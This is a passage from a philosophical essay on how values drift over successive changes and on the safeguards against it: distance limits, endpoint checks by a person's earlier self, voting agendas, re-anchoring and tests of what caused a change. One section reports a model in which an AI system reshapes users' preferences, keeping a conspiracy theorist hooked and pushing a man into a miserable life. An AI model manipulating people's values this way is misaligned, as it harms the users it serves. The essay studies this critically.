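| Half of the way | 40 |
| Three-fifths of the way | 50 |
| All of the way | Never |

At three-fifths she reaches (90,20), the same endpoint she would have reached with no limit, and believes she has kept to the rule.

Memory can also make the past seem less like the present than it was. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* reports that, a week after a US election, Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about her chances than they had been, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic about the outcome. Someone who made the same mistake about her values would overestimate how far they had moved and stop changing them too soon. However, the voters were recalling predictions, and memory for values may work differently.

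A written record made at the start solves most of this problem, but a reader at (66,38) may still interpret its words according to her new outlook. For example, she might have meant obedience when she wrote "respect for elders" but later read it as little more than politeness.

### How distance depends on description

Suppose a country's baseline lists ten groups of people and gives four of them full rights. If changing one entry counts as 10 points, extending full rights to three more groups counts as 30, so a limit of 20 forbids it. Now suppose the baseline is instead the principle that all persons count equally. If the country's members excluded the three groups only because of a mistaken belief about them, correcting that belief does not change the principle, so the distance is zero.

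Both descriptions of what people valued could be accurate. A supporter of the change will choose the principle, and an opponent will choose the list. General principles don't reliably allow progress while blocking drift. If Armstrong 1 wrote his baseline as "care about others", Armstrong 5's concern for viruses might look like just a generous application of it. A detailed baseline blocks both improvements and corruptions that a vague one would let through.

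Weights have a similar effect. In the two-value example, tradition and freedom count equally, so four steps of (+4,−3) take the person exactly 20 points from (50,50). If a point of tradition counts double, each step is √(8² + 3²), or about 8.5 points, long. She can take only two steps, to (58,44), before a third would break the limit. If a point of tradition counts half, each step is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6 points, and she can take five steps, to (70,35). Her starting values and her limit of 20 are the same in each case. Changing the limit to compensate would keep the number of steps in this direction at four, but it would allow more or less change in other directions.

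One of Armstrong's readers objected that some values matter much more than others. He cared a great deal about reducing intense suffering, but wouldn't mind if his descendants replaced literature, democracy and even the human species with something he couldn't understand, as long as they were happy and suffered little. If he had ten important values and ninety unimportant ones, the unimportant ones could drift very far without anything going wrong by his standards. He concluded that choosing the dimensions or the measure arbitrarily would produce arbitrary results.

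The same reader considered a measure called the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the items on two lists that appear on only one of them. Someone who starts with four values and loses one has moved 25%, while someone who keeps all four and comes to appreciate four new things has moved 50%. By this measure, broadening one's values can be a bigger departure than abandoning a quarter of them. The reader doubted that it was a good choice but didn't know what would be.

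Armstrong proposed measuring distance by what the change would cost according to the starting values. Let *U* be the starting values and *V* the new ones. Then

*d*(*U*, *V*) = (how well things go by *U* if someone pursues *U*) − (how well things go by *U* if someone pursues *V*).

Suppose three generations each have to decide what to do with a valley. The founders score keeping the forest at 10, clearing it for grazing at 8 and flooding it for a reservoir at 0. Their children score the forest at 0, grazing at 10 and the reservoir at 9. The grandchildren want the reservoir. If the children decide, the founders lose 10 − 8 = 2 points, and if the grandchildren decide, the children lose 10 − 9 = 1 point. But if the grandchildren decide, the founders lose 10 points, far more than the two smaller losses combined. This can't happen with ordinary distances, because the direct route between two places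 is never longer than a route through a third. Armstrong's measure breaks that rule, as he says. It is also asymmetrical, because the founders lose 2 points when the children's values replace theirs, while the children lose 10 in the reverse case.

The first oddity is an advantage for a distance limit, because two steps that each look small to the people taking them can still show up as a large departure when measured from the start. The measure also handles the reader's unimportant values, since losing something the founders never cared about adds nothing to the distance. Its main weakness is that the distance depends on circumstances. Until someone works out how to build a dam, the grandchildren might choose grazing, and their values would appear to be only 2 points from the founders'. Once a dam became possible, the distance would jump to 10 even though nobody's values had changed. Another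 reader made the related point that what a set of values recommends depends partly on how easy different good things are to produce, so measuring distance by recommendations requires assumptions about the world.

No measure of distance seems to avoid these problems entirely. People can at least choose one before they know which changes it will block, and prevent their later selves from revising it. Otherwise, someone who reached the limit could always redescribe her values so that they seemed to have hardly changed.

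### What a limit of 20 points allows

With equal weights and a limit of 20 points from (50,50), the route towards tradition stops at (66,38) and the route towards freedom stops at (34,62). These endpoints are 40 points apart, while the two ten-step routes without a limit end 100 points apart. The limit therefore reduces path-dependence but doesn't remove it.

Lowering the limit brings the possible endpoints closer together, but it also shrinks the range of values she can ever adopt:

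| Limit | Greatest distance between two endpoints | Share of all possible positions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 10 points | 0.8% |
| 20 points | 40 points | 12.6% |
| 40 points | 80 points | 50.3% |
| 50 points | 100 points | 78.5% |

Only a limit of zero would make the endpoint independent of the route, and it would do so by forbidding all change.

The limit also gives no one a reason to stay near the centre. A person who moves steadily in one direction reaches it after four steps, while someone whose steps are random typically takes about sixteen. At (66,38) she would still approve of moving to (70,35), just as the 95% Gandhi would approve of a sixth pill, so someone has to enforce the limit against her wishes. If she could make (66,38) her new baseline, she could move another 20 points. Under the original limit, she can still move along the edge or back towards the centre,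 and with enough steps she could go from (66,38) to (34,62).

The drawback is that the limit forbids every improvement more than 20 points from the start. Suppose that, by the standard of someone who would give more weight to freedom, the best values are at (26,82), 40 points from the start. The person can get no closer than (38,66), which is halfway there, however much she learns. The limit also keeps her from (74,18), which is equally far in the opposite direction and might be terrible. Because the limit depends only on distance, it can't permit one and forbid the other.

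Armstrong tells those who trust a process to lead people to moral truth that, if the outcome is as good as they expect, adding a link to present values shouldn't change it very much. With a distance limit, this is true only if the good values are close to present ones. Armstrong also notes that some moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, expect the truth to include things that would horrify people today. If they are right, a fixed limit would permanently keep people from reaching it.

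He proposes a penalty for moving too far instead of a fixed limit, so that a large change remains possible if it brings a large enough benefit. For example, suppose the penalty is *d*²/80 for a distance of *d* points, and each point of change is worth *v*. The net benefit, *vd* − *d*²/80, is greatest when *d* = 40*v*. A change worth half a unit per point should then go 20 points, and one worth one unit per point should go 40, which is far enough to reach (26,82).

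But someone has to estimate *v*. If the person's later selves do it, their estimate may rise as their values drift, and an enthusiastic later self who scores a change at 2 units per point could justify going 80 points. A fixed limit applies however strongly she wants to cross it, so it is the safer rule if her judgment has worsened but the more harmful one if it has improved.

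## Letting the starting values judge the endpoint

Unlike a distance limit, an endpoint check lets the starting self accept (26,82) and refuse (74,18), because she considers where the steps lead, not only how far they go. If she refuses an endpoint, people have to reject some step on the way to it, even if that step looked sensible on its own.

Armstrong defended this kind of reasoning in *Integral versus differential ethics*, using a puzzle about populations. Most people believe that adding happy lives makes the world better, and that sharing happiness more fairly at least doesn't make it worse. In an invented example, 1,000 people start with a welfare of 100 each. Adding 1,000 more people at 20 and sharing everything equally gives 2,000 people at 60. Each further round of the same kind doubles the population and cuts each person's welfare by 40%. After nine rounds in total, there are 512,000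 people at about 1, with lives barely worth living. The two beliefs imply that this world is better than the first, which philosophers call the *repugnant conclusion*.

A *differential* reasoner accepts the conclusion because each step seems right, while an *integral* reasoner is surer that the conclusion is wrong than that every step is right, and infers that at least one step must be wrong. Armstrong leans towards integral reasoning. He suspects that philosophers overuse the differential kind because it lets them take an idea apart and appeal to simple principles. He jokes that someone who took apart "human life is valuable" this way might end up valuing the exchange of energy across nerve cell membranes.

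In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, he admits that integral reasoning sets a fairly arbitrary barrier, since the step it rejects may be no worse than its neighbours. The same problem arises in deciding how many grains make a heap. He suggests using step-by-step criteria, such as consistency, and letting an overall criterion override them if they lead too far. Two-sided approval is a step-by-step criterion, and an endpoint check would be the override.

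### Looking for the bad step

Several readers replied that any path to a bad endpoint must contain a bad step, which careful people could find. One expected that, with well-defined units, the steps would add up to the total, so any mismatch would reveal a miscalculation. Another hoped that a perfect step-by-step reasoner would spot the flaw at once, without looking ahead. If they are right, people should find and correct the mistake, and need not veto a step because of where it leads.

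This is partly true. Let V(*s*) be the starting self's score for a state *s*. For a series of steps from *s*₀ to *s*ₙ,

V(*s*ₙ) − V(*s*₀) = [V(*s*₁) − V(*s*₀)] + [V(*s*₂) − V(*s*₁)] + … + [V(*s*ₙ) − V(*s*ₙ₋₁)].

If the left side is negative, at least one bracket on the right is negative. So if one judge scores the whole route on one scale, any route to a bad endpoint includes a bad step. On the scale of the valley's founders, flooding the grazing land accounts for 8 of the 10 points lost, so it is the obvious step to stop. Their children missed it because they used a different scale.

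But knowing that a bad step exists doesn't always tell people what to do. If the person at (50,50) scores every state by how near it is to her own values, each of the ten steps to (90,20) lowers the score by 5 points, so no step stands out. A bad step may also be worth taking if it is the only way to reach something better.

Examining smaller steps may not help either. One reader pointed out that if the error in judging a step is proportional to the step's size, no choice of size will make the steps add up correctly. Suppose people overlook 0.2 points of harm for every point of change. They then miss 10 points of harm over ten steps of 5 points, and the same amount over fifty steps of 1 point. Smaller steps help only if the error shrinks faster than the step. If the harm people overlook is 0.04 times the square of the step's size, they still miss 10 points over ten steps of 5 points, but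 only 2 over fifty steps of 1 point.

When each step seems acceptable but the endpoint doesn't, the mismatch also doesn't show which judgment is wrong. The mistake could be in the verdict on the endpoint, which is why some readers of the population puzzle accepted the repugnant conclusion. An endpoint check is therefore only as reliable as its judge, who could be the original self as she was, the original self once she knows the relevant facts, or the original self after arguing with the final self.

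### The original self as she was

The simplest version rules out a change if the person would now object to its eventual results. A reader of Armstrong's chain feared that this rule would let a racist stay racist for ever. It would also keep devout people from losing their faith if the prospect would appall them now.

In the two-value example, this judge accepts no endpoint more than 5 points from her own values. Her endpoint check is therefore just a very tight distance limit, which rules out even (58,44).

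She is hard to manipulate, since people only have to tell her where the steps lead. But her ignorance can do more damage here than under two-sided approval. Another reader imagined an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same reasons would next give rights to women. He might approve of the first reform if he considered it alone, but he refuses because he foresees the second, which his false beliefs about women lead him to oppose.

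Yudkowsky (2004) asked in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* whether the past should have a veto over the future. He thought America in 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have turned against abolition if they had known it would lead to them. He expected that any good future would contain something to horrify people today, because their descendants would have improved on them.

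Yudkowsky still took seriously the idea of a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the future a powerful AI system is about to bring about and answers only yes or no. A judge limited to one such answer can stop a disaster but can't steer the outcome towards his own preferences. Yudkowsky left open whether the system would need one. He also said that if terrorists were building the system, he would want them to surround their judge with safeguards, because they might otherwise discover that everyone would end up an atheist and be tempted to meddle.

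A judge who rejects every endpoint that offends her intuitions might have to reject them all. One of Armstrong's readers remarked that every theory of population ethics seemed to have some highly counterintuitive result, and another replied that philosophers had proved this, citing work by Gustaf Arrhenius and others. If so, the judge would also have to reject her own theory.

### The original self with the facts

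Giving the judge more information seems to improve her verdict without replacing her values. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A hasn't really helped him. Similarly, Loeb observes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that his wish to see a man hanged would vanish if he learned that the man was the defence attorney and not the accused.

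Learning the facts would change the racist's verdict if he excludes a group only because he believes something false about its members, but not if he understands the group well and just cares more about his own. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's chain accepted this, saying that some racists' informed values might never lead away from racism.

Facts can also show that a change is smaller than it looks. A reader compared Armstrong 1 to children who learn that they will one day care more about work and less about play, and who try to solve the "problem of growing up". Someone replied that adults mostly worry about jobs and bills in order to keep the quality of life they had as children. A child who understood this could accept much of the change by her own standards, though she might still refuse to become an adult who values work for its own sake.

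It is hard to decide which facts to give the judge. Another participant pointed out that telling her everything would amount to giving her the final self's whole argument. But selecting the morally relevant facts requires already knowing a good deal about what matters morally, which is the question the judge is meant to settle. Whoever selects the facts can also mislead her without lying. For example, someone could turn a fair-minded person against an ethnic group using only true statements, by describing every crime committed by that group and none committed by any other.

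*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) proposes a partial remedy for drift in institutions run by AI systems. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of a system with the original values, which has had no chance to drift, and tells it only what it needs to know. To reduce the influence of any one explanation, the institution can start several copies, inform them in different ways, let some advise on how to inform the others, and have them discuss the case.

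Majority votes among such copies would remove much of the random error. If each of five copies has an independent 20% chance of giving the wrong verdict, the majority is wrong just under 6% of the time. But if the same misleading explanation would fool any of them, adding copies makes no difference. A very cautious institution might then keep its systems away from whatever makes them disagree. At the extreme, as *AGI and Lock-in* notes, this would mean halting progress in philosophy, which would protect the starting values by keeping the systems that judge by them ignorant.

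Ordinary people have no copy of their younger selves, so they can only consult old records, ask someone who still holds values similar to their old ones, or try to predict the endpoint before they set out. Prediction follows the rule most closely because the actual starting self judges the endpoint, but that self has to trust the prediction.

### The original self after an argument

A third proposal from the discussion of Armstrong's chain is to simulate an argument between Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7. If Armstrong 7 convinces Armstrong 1, the endpoint is accepted. If Armstrong 1 is persuaded of Armstrong 4's values but not Armstrong 7's, the process stops at the last version that persuades him.

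This gives even the racist who knows all the facts some chance of changing his mind. It also lets people approve of larger changes. Yudkowsky distinguishes three distances between a person and what she would want after more thought:

- At a **short distance**, she would readily agree once someone explained it.
- At a **medium distance**, she would need a long education and much argument, after which it would seem obvious.
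- At a **long distance**, she would find it incomprehensible.

A judge who is given only the facts can approve changes a short distance from her starting values. Arguments can lead her to approve changes at a medium distance, but nothing makes her competent to judge changes at a long distance. Yudkowsky could imagine handing decisions over to a later self he couldn't understand, but only for a reason he could understand.

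He also suggested listening to distant selves more readily when they say no than when they say yes. If selves we can't understand would probably greatly value cheesecake, that is probably a good reason to stop people destroying it, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. An endpoint check could use the same asymmetry, so that a later self could easily warn Armstrong 1 against a mistake but would need a much better case to persuade him to do something new.

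Someone in the discussion asked whether "convinced" would include being convinced by hypnosis, brainwashing or manipulation. Armstrong 7 might consider hypnosis ethical. If he believes that he is wiser, and that the time spent arguing could be used to save lives, he may think it wrong to persuade Armstrong 1 any other way.

The proposer then barred either side from using methods that the other would regard as brainwashing or unfair manipulation if he knew all the facts, and added that the system corrects false statements. If the two can't agree on rules of argument, the earlier self presumably remains unconvinced. Another participant considered a text-only channel that allows only conditional statements with probabilities attached, but didn't know whether it would prevent brainwashing or how many racists would change their minds through it.

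These restrictions help most against tricks that Armstrong 1 would recognise if someone pointed them out. They help less when the argument gradually changes the values he uses to assess it. A long discussion meant to prevent drift may itself take him through all seven stages, so that the person who says yes at the end is no longer Armstrong 1.

One way to limit this is to let the starting self judge the route as well as the endpoint. Armstrong thinks the goodness of a population depends partly on its history, so two populations with the same welfare today may not be equally good. Similarly, the person at (50,50) could accept moving to (26,82) by learning about the world but refuse to get there through hypnosis. She would still need some way to tell which had happened, and a later self taught by a gifted manipulator may sincerely report that she learned a great deal.

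### Whether the ordinary self must agree to be idealised

Giving the judge facts or arguments turns her into an idealised version of herself. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), the philosopher Connie Rosati questions why a real person should defer to such a version. She starts from choices between, for example, a religious and a secular life, or a life in the arts and one in business. Each life would give the person different loves and hates. On the accounts Rosati criticizes, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her.

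A review by Norlin (1995) sets out her two objections. The first is that the ordinary person may not care what her fully informed adviser wants. Someone who lacks empathy and constantly points out her friends' faults won't understand how this makes them feel. Her adviser has to feel empathy to understand it. But she may then not care about the adviser's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would want it.

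Her second objection is that such an adviser may be impossible. To appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity, the adviser would have to be two very different kinds of person. Someone who could become either at will might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this is a serious difficulty but doesn't prove that no such adviser could exist. He also points out that the objections apply to a judge who knows everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept one who knows only as much as the person herself can know.

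In later work, Rosati proposed a two-part test. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, calls it the most influential alternative to her own view. Under the test, something can be good for a person only if she would care about it for herself under certain improved conditions, and only if she would also care, when she is in an ordinary state, calm and reasonably informed, about what she would want under those conditions. Her ordinary self therefore has to endorse the improved conditions, though she needn't know in advance what she would want under them.

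In an endpoint check, the starting self can agree in advance to accept what she would think after reading widely and talking to people she disagrees with, and refuse to accept what she would think after hypnosis. Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how this might work in a harder case. Fred decides to murder Steve because he hates him, though he says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A later Fred who had done so would be horrified by the plan, and the present Fred has some reason to respect that verdict because he already wants to become that person. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu, 1997) defends informed judges along these lines, by treating personal ideals as part of what motivates someone now.

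The racist can defeat this test by refusing to authorise any process that might change his mind. Requiring him to decide in an "ordinary calm and reasonably informed state" helps only if he is currently upset or misinformed, and someone has to decide how much information is reasonable.

Hawkins thinks that a good has to engage the person living with it, but that the person need not be able to recognise it as good in advance. For example, it is very hard to believe that being a newspaper writer is good in itself for a woman who finds no pleasure, happiness or value in writing. But the best choice for someone may require her to change so much that she can't see its merits beforehand. If Hawkins is right, giving the starting self a veto could deprive a person of the best life open to her. Hawkins's argument is about what benefits someone, so it doesn't show that Armstrong 7 should be free to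 end all life because he would find it satisfying.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) raises a more general problem for the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealised version of her would value. The view is attractive because it allows her to be wrong about her values even if no moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes. But there are many ways to idealise her, such as giving her different experiences or companions, or showing her arguments in a different order, and the resulting selves may disagree. Her idealised self can't settle which method is best, because someone must first choose which idealised self to ask. Carlsmith thinks imagined wiser selves can still be useful advisers, but that a person may have to decide for herself which of them to trust.

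This affects all three judges. Once a judge is allowed to learn or argue, her verdict can depend on how she reaches it, so a check by "the starting values" may not have a single answer.

### What a final vote leaves open

A society may check an endpoint by majority vote, and voting theory shows how much such a check can achieve. In *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control* (1976), the political scientist Richard McKelvey studied voters who each have a favourite position and prefer whatever lies nearer to it. He proved that when the positions vary in two or more dimensions, a series of majority-approved steps can usually lead from any position to any other. The exception is when some position would not lose a majority vote to any alternative, which requires an unusual balance of opinion. Because a different majority may approve each step,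 the group can move this far without any voter changing her values.

In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast (1984) examined how voting rules limit this. If the final vote is between the surviving proposal and the status quo, the result can only be the status quo or something a majority prefers to it.

Suppose that a village's charter puts obedience first, and three equally large factions are considering a replacement. They rank the possibilities as follows:

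| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Liberty | Equality | Charity | Obedience | Glory |
| Weavers | Equality | Charity | Glory | Liberty | Obedience |
| Soldiers | Charity | Obedience | Glory | Liberty | Equality |

Without a final check, two votes can take the village from obedience to glory. The farmers and weavers prefer liberty to obedience, so liberty wins the first vote. The weavers and soldiers prefer glory to liberty, so glory wins the second. But the farmers and soldiers prefer obedience to glory, so a final vote between glory and the old charter would block the change.

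Liberty, equality and charity would each pass the final vote. Between themselves they form a circle, because liberty beats equality, equality beats charity and charity beats liberty. The person who sets the order can therefore choose the winner:

- If liberty faces equality and the winner faces charity, the village adopts charity.
- If equality faces charity and the winner faces liberty, it adopts liberty.
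- If charity faces liberty and the winner faces equality, it adopts equality.

The organiser can even preserve obedience. After liberty wins in the second voting order, he adds a vote between liberty and glory. Glory wins, then loses the final vote to obedience, so the old charter survives even though all three factions prefer charity to obedience.

This assumes that the villagers vote for whichever option they like better at each stage. If they look ahead, as the voters do in much of Shepsle and Weingast's analysis, the first order produces equality instead of charity. The farmers realise that liberty would lose the next vote, so they support equality straight away. The organiser can still get any of the three replacements by changing the order.

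An endpoint check for one person has the same gap. Suppose her starting self at (50,50), knowing the facts, would accept either (26,82) or (50,90). These are about 25 points apart, and the order of the steps determines which one she reaches. A manipulator can't take her to (90,20) if she would refuse it, but he can choose among the endpoints she would accept. The check makes the result less dependent on the route only to the extent that her starting self is selective.

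### Aiming for what the starting values want

People, or the systems that assist them, could go beyond a veto and actively pursue what the starting values favour, which might seem safer. Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in their model of an AI system that can change a person's preferences. The person's initial self scores everything that happens, including events after her preferences have changed, and the system picks the plan with the highest total.

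One result is lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best plan is to keep showing him conspiracies. If he returned to his natural outlook, the system would convert him again, against the wishes he had by then. Regularly asking him for his preferences again might not help, because he would repeat them if he were still a conspiracy theorist. Similarly, if a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he approves of his own unhealthy habits of thought, it would encourage those habits, even if he would have come to question them.

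Conversely, the system can move a person away from his initial values because that is the best way to satisfy them. The would-be poet gives the highest score to a future in which he writes poetry, so the system pushes him into that life and keeps him there, although his later self scores it at −10 at every step. Carroll and colleagues show that the later self can be arbitrarily miserable in such cases, because only the first self's scores count.

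The poet's case also shows how an endpoint check can go wrong, since his starting self would approve the endpoint if he looked only at the poems. A judge therefore has to consider what the person will value at the end as well as what she will do. Even then, a starting self who cares only about achievements may not object to losing the values that made her want them. So an endpoint check, unlike a distance limit, doesn't necessarily keep anyone close to the baseline.

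Carroll and colleagues also consider scoring events by the preferences the person would have developed without the system. This allows natural growth, but it gives up the chance for the system to help her improve further, and it would still push the poet into poetry.

### Why the starting values should count

Someone who has reached (26,82) may ask why a person who no longer exists should have any say. The answer depends on what one thinks values are.

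For a moral realist, who thinks some values are correct whatever anyone believes, the starting values matter as evidence. On this view, the starting self's horror at Armstrong 7 suggests that the process went wrong, but a good enough argument could outweigh it. How much weight the horror deserves depends on whether the early self or the later one is more reliable. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that, if some form of moral realism is true, institutions that keep investigating philosophical questions would end up behaving alike from very different starting points. Their starting values would then make little difference, and a strict endpoint check would mainly protect institutions that refuse to investigate.

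An anti-realist, who thinks that no such independent truth exists, can give a more direct answer. Any judgment about which values to have must rely on some values, and the starting self has her own. She doesn't need to show that they are independently true before she tries to prevent a future she abhors. Her values may include a wish to learn and become better, as Fred's do, so this answer doesn't commit her to staying as she is.

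But Armstrong 7 can make the same argument for his own values. So although the anti-realist's answer gives Armstrong 1 a reason to set up an endpoint check, it gives Armstrong 7 no reason to respect that check, except where they still share some values.

Others would let values drift. They argue that people would hold different values if their circumstances had been different, and that new values may suit new conditions better. They see resistance to change as mere attachment to the familiar.

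This is a useful correction to treating every departure from the baseline as a loss. But all values have a causal history, including those at the endpoint and the preference for letting go, so that history can't show which values are worth keeping. Saying that new values "suit" new conditions also requires a standard. Cruelty may help a group survive in a brutal society, but someone who cares about victims of cruelty has a reason to resist becoming cruel, even if she would later be comfortable with it.

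## Combining safeguards and comparing several paths

A fixed distance limit stops a person who starts at (50,50) from reaching either (26,82) or (74,18), and an endpoint check leaves the choice between them to the starting self, who may know too little to choose well. More elaborate designs try to allow progress without letting values drift without limit. People can move the baseline from time to time, fix only the rules for changing values, ask what caused a change, or repeat the reflection several times and compare the results.

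### Moving the baseline

A fixed baseline would eventually hold adults to the values they had at eighteen. *Re-anchoring* avoids this by replacing the old baseline with people's current values, while keeping the limit the same size. People might re-anchor on a schedule, such as every ten years, or whenever their new values pass some test.

Suppose that the person in the two-value example has a limit of 20 points, moves steadily towards tradition, and re-anchors each time she reaches the edge:

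| Round | Baseline | Edge she reaches | Distance from (50,50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (50,50) | (66,38) | 20 |
| 2 | (66,38) | (82,26) | 40 |
| 3 | (82,26) | (98,14) | 60 |

She has never been more than 20 points from her current baseline, but after three rounds she is further from (50,50) than ten steps with no limit would have taken her. If she had set out towards freedom, three rounds would have taken her to (2,86), which is 120 points from (98,14). The baseline itself now drifts, in steps of 20 points instead of 5.

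Re-anchoring on a schedule turns the distance limit into a speed limit. If the baseline moves every ten years, a person can change by at most 20 points per decade. Someone who changes by 5 points a year will hit the limit after four years and have to wait six more before changing further. Someone who changes by 2 points a year will never be held back by the rule, although slow drift is the hardest kind for people to see.

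At each re-anchoring, she could move the baseline halfway to her present values instead of all the way. Her total change could then reach 40 points after three rounds instead of 60, but each further round would allow another 10. If she instead halved the limit at each re-anchoring, the total would never exceed 40 points, much as with shrinking steps.

The effect of re-anchoring after a test depends on who judges the test. The person at the edge will approve her own values. If her original self judges them, the test is an endpoint check. A compromise is to let the self at each baseline judge the next one, so that the self at (50,50) judges (66,38) and the self at (66,38) judges (82,26). But each self might accept the next baseline, and the self at (50,50) would never judge (98,14).

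Allowing repeated attempts weakens any test that sometimes passes bad baselines. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad baseline one time in five, and people may try again every year with an independent chance of success. A bad baseline then has an 89% chance of passing within ten years. Longer waits between attempts would lower that figure but would also delay good baselines that failed by chance.

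Re-anchoring is attractive because moving the baseline once, to (38,66), would bring (26,82) within reach, but moving it once to (62,34) would also bring (74,18) within reach. People who re-anchor therefore need something other than distance to tell a good new baseline from a bad one.

### Fixing the rules and letting the values move

Another design divides values into two layers. The upper layer contains fixed rules about how values may change. The lower layer contains ordinary values, which people may revise as long as they follow those rules. For example, a woman might make it a fixed rule to change her opinion of a group only after listening to its members, while leaving the opinion itself open to revision.

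People already have preferences about their own preferences, such as wishing they were more generous, and these provide some material for an upper layer. Armstrong used these *meta-preferences* in a research agenda on how an AI system could combine one person's contradictory preferences into a consistent whole. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the scheme as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level.

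Suppose a man gives loyalty to his own group a weight of 6 and fairness to strangers a weight of 4, so loyalty takes priority when they conflict. He also wishes he were less partial. If that wish halves the weight of loyalty to 3, fairness outweighs it, and he has improved by a standard he already held.

Armstrong orders the levels so that a meta-preference affects only the preferences below it. Otherwise, a preference could act on itself. A wish for simple values, for example, is itself simple, so it could keep increasing its own weight. He also noticed that if someone wants to believe whatever a long and convincing theory tells her, and that wish goes into the upper layer, any sufficiently persuasive speaker can change the preferences in the lower layer. He would therefore accept a preference that depends on hearing an argument only if a short stretch of information, unlikely to manipulate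 her, could meet that condition.

A fixed rule can protect values even if the endpoint still depends on the route. Suppose the person at (50,50) adopts a permanent rule that neither tradition nor freedom may fall below 30. This rules out (90,20), (10,80) and (74,18), and it prevents a value from disappearing along with the reason for restoring it. But she can still reach (100,30) or (30,100), which are 99 points apart. She can't reach (26,82), because its score for tradition is 4 points too low. If those are the best values by some standard, a small mistake in the rule has permanently ruled them out.

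The mistake is worse when the rule controls what counts as evidence. A town might allow any custom to be changed, but only on the testimony of property owners. It could still improve its farming, but it couldn't learn from its servants that the rule treats them unfairly, because their complaints don't count. A mistake in this rule affects every later decision, including those that might have corrected it, and not just the decisions that involve a particular value.

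Such mistakes are likely. The scheme would work well if people were reliable about how to reason about their preferences, but *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that they often recommend methods that would be disastrous if anyone carried them out. Armstrong's method is also meant to capture a person's preferences without making her a better person, so although it removes preferences that rest on factual errors, the result for a cruel person would still be cruel.

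People could test a rule before making it permanent. In the discussion of the objection, one participant suggested that a system should find every reasonable way of generalising from what people have said, construct cases where these generalisations conflict, and ask people about them. The town might be asked what should happen when a servant is the only witness to a crime. Someone replied that people's answers about unfamiliar cases can be contradictory, and that they sometimes say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. That is a reason to ask about realistic cases, but doing so leaves the rule untested in the unfamiliar circumstances that drift may create.

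Some people would fix only their *terminal* values, the things they want for their own sake, and let their other values change. This would work well if they could tell which values were terminal. A man who has worked hard for forty years may not know whether he values work itself or the security it gave his family, and he would have to decide before fixing either one. If he leaves himself a way to correct the fixed values later, he needs another rule for when and how to do it, and that rule may also be mistaken.

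### Asking what caused a change

A third design allows changes that come from evidence and argument and blocks those that come from pressure or manipulation. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values and argues that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones.

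Ammann illustrates the difference with three people who come to love jazz:

- **Daniel** suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he appreciates the music.
- **Elsa** joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it.
- **Finley** has no view of jazz until a video platform's recommendations lead them to watch a great deal about it and become obsessed.

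Daniel's change seems acceptable and Elsa's doesn't, although both end up with the same love of jazz. A rule based only on the endpoint would have to treat them alike. Ammann's criterion is how far people direct the change themselves and remain able to slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult undermined Elsa's ability to do so. Finley's case is unclear because the platform weakened their control much less than a cult would, but its recommendations served the company's interests more than Finley's.

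This test could separate some cases with identical scores, such as Bob's and Diana's. If Diana set up her AI trainer herself and can switch it off, its nudges look legitimate even when she is too tired to want them. Showing Bob conspiracy material without asking him doesn't look legitimate. But the test requires a reliable history of the change, and people's own reports may not provide one. For example, the volunteers who defended reversed survey answers didn't know that a strip of glue had changed their answers.

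The philosopher John Christman developed a more exact historical test. He started from theories by Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, in which people act autonomously when they endorse the desires that move them. According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, Christman's crucial advance was to consider also how a person acquired her beliefs and desires. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire:

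1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance did not (or would not) come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Daniel meets all three conditions. Elsa may meet the first if she happily let the cult change her, but drugs and coercive persuasion would make her fail the second.

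The conditions are harder to apply to gradual drift. Parfit's young Russian would have resisted losing his ideals, but at thirty-five he might not have minded losing the last of them. The first condition, as Mele quotes it, doesn't specify whether the younger or the older man has to accept the process. If the younger man's resistance is decisive, the test resembles a veto by the starting values. But the whole series of changes can pass, one step at a time, if he judges each change only as it happens.

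Each of Armstrong's seven versions wants the next change, and nobody drugs or deceives him, so they could also pass, except perhaps at the circular step.

Good causes can also lead to different endpoints. Suppose a library contains ten sound arguments for more tradition and ten equally sound ones for more freedom, and each moves a reader by one 5-point step. A reader who starts at (50,50) and reads all twenty ends up back where she started. If she reads only the arguments for tradition, she reaches (90,20), and by then she may have little interest in the arguments for freedom. She has changed her values only in response to good arguments, so the test would have to examine which arguments she missed as well as those she read.

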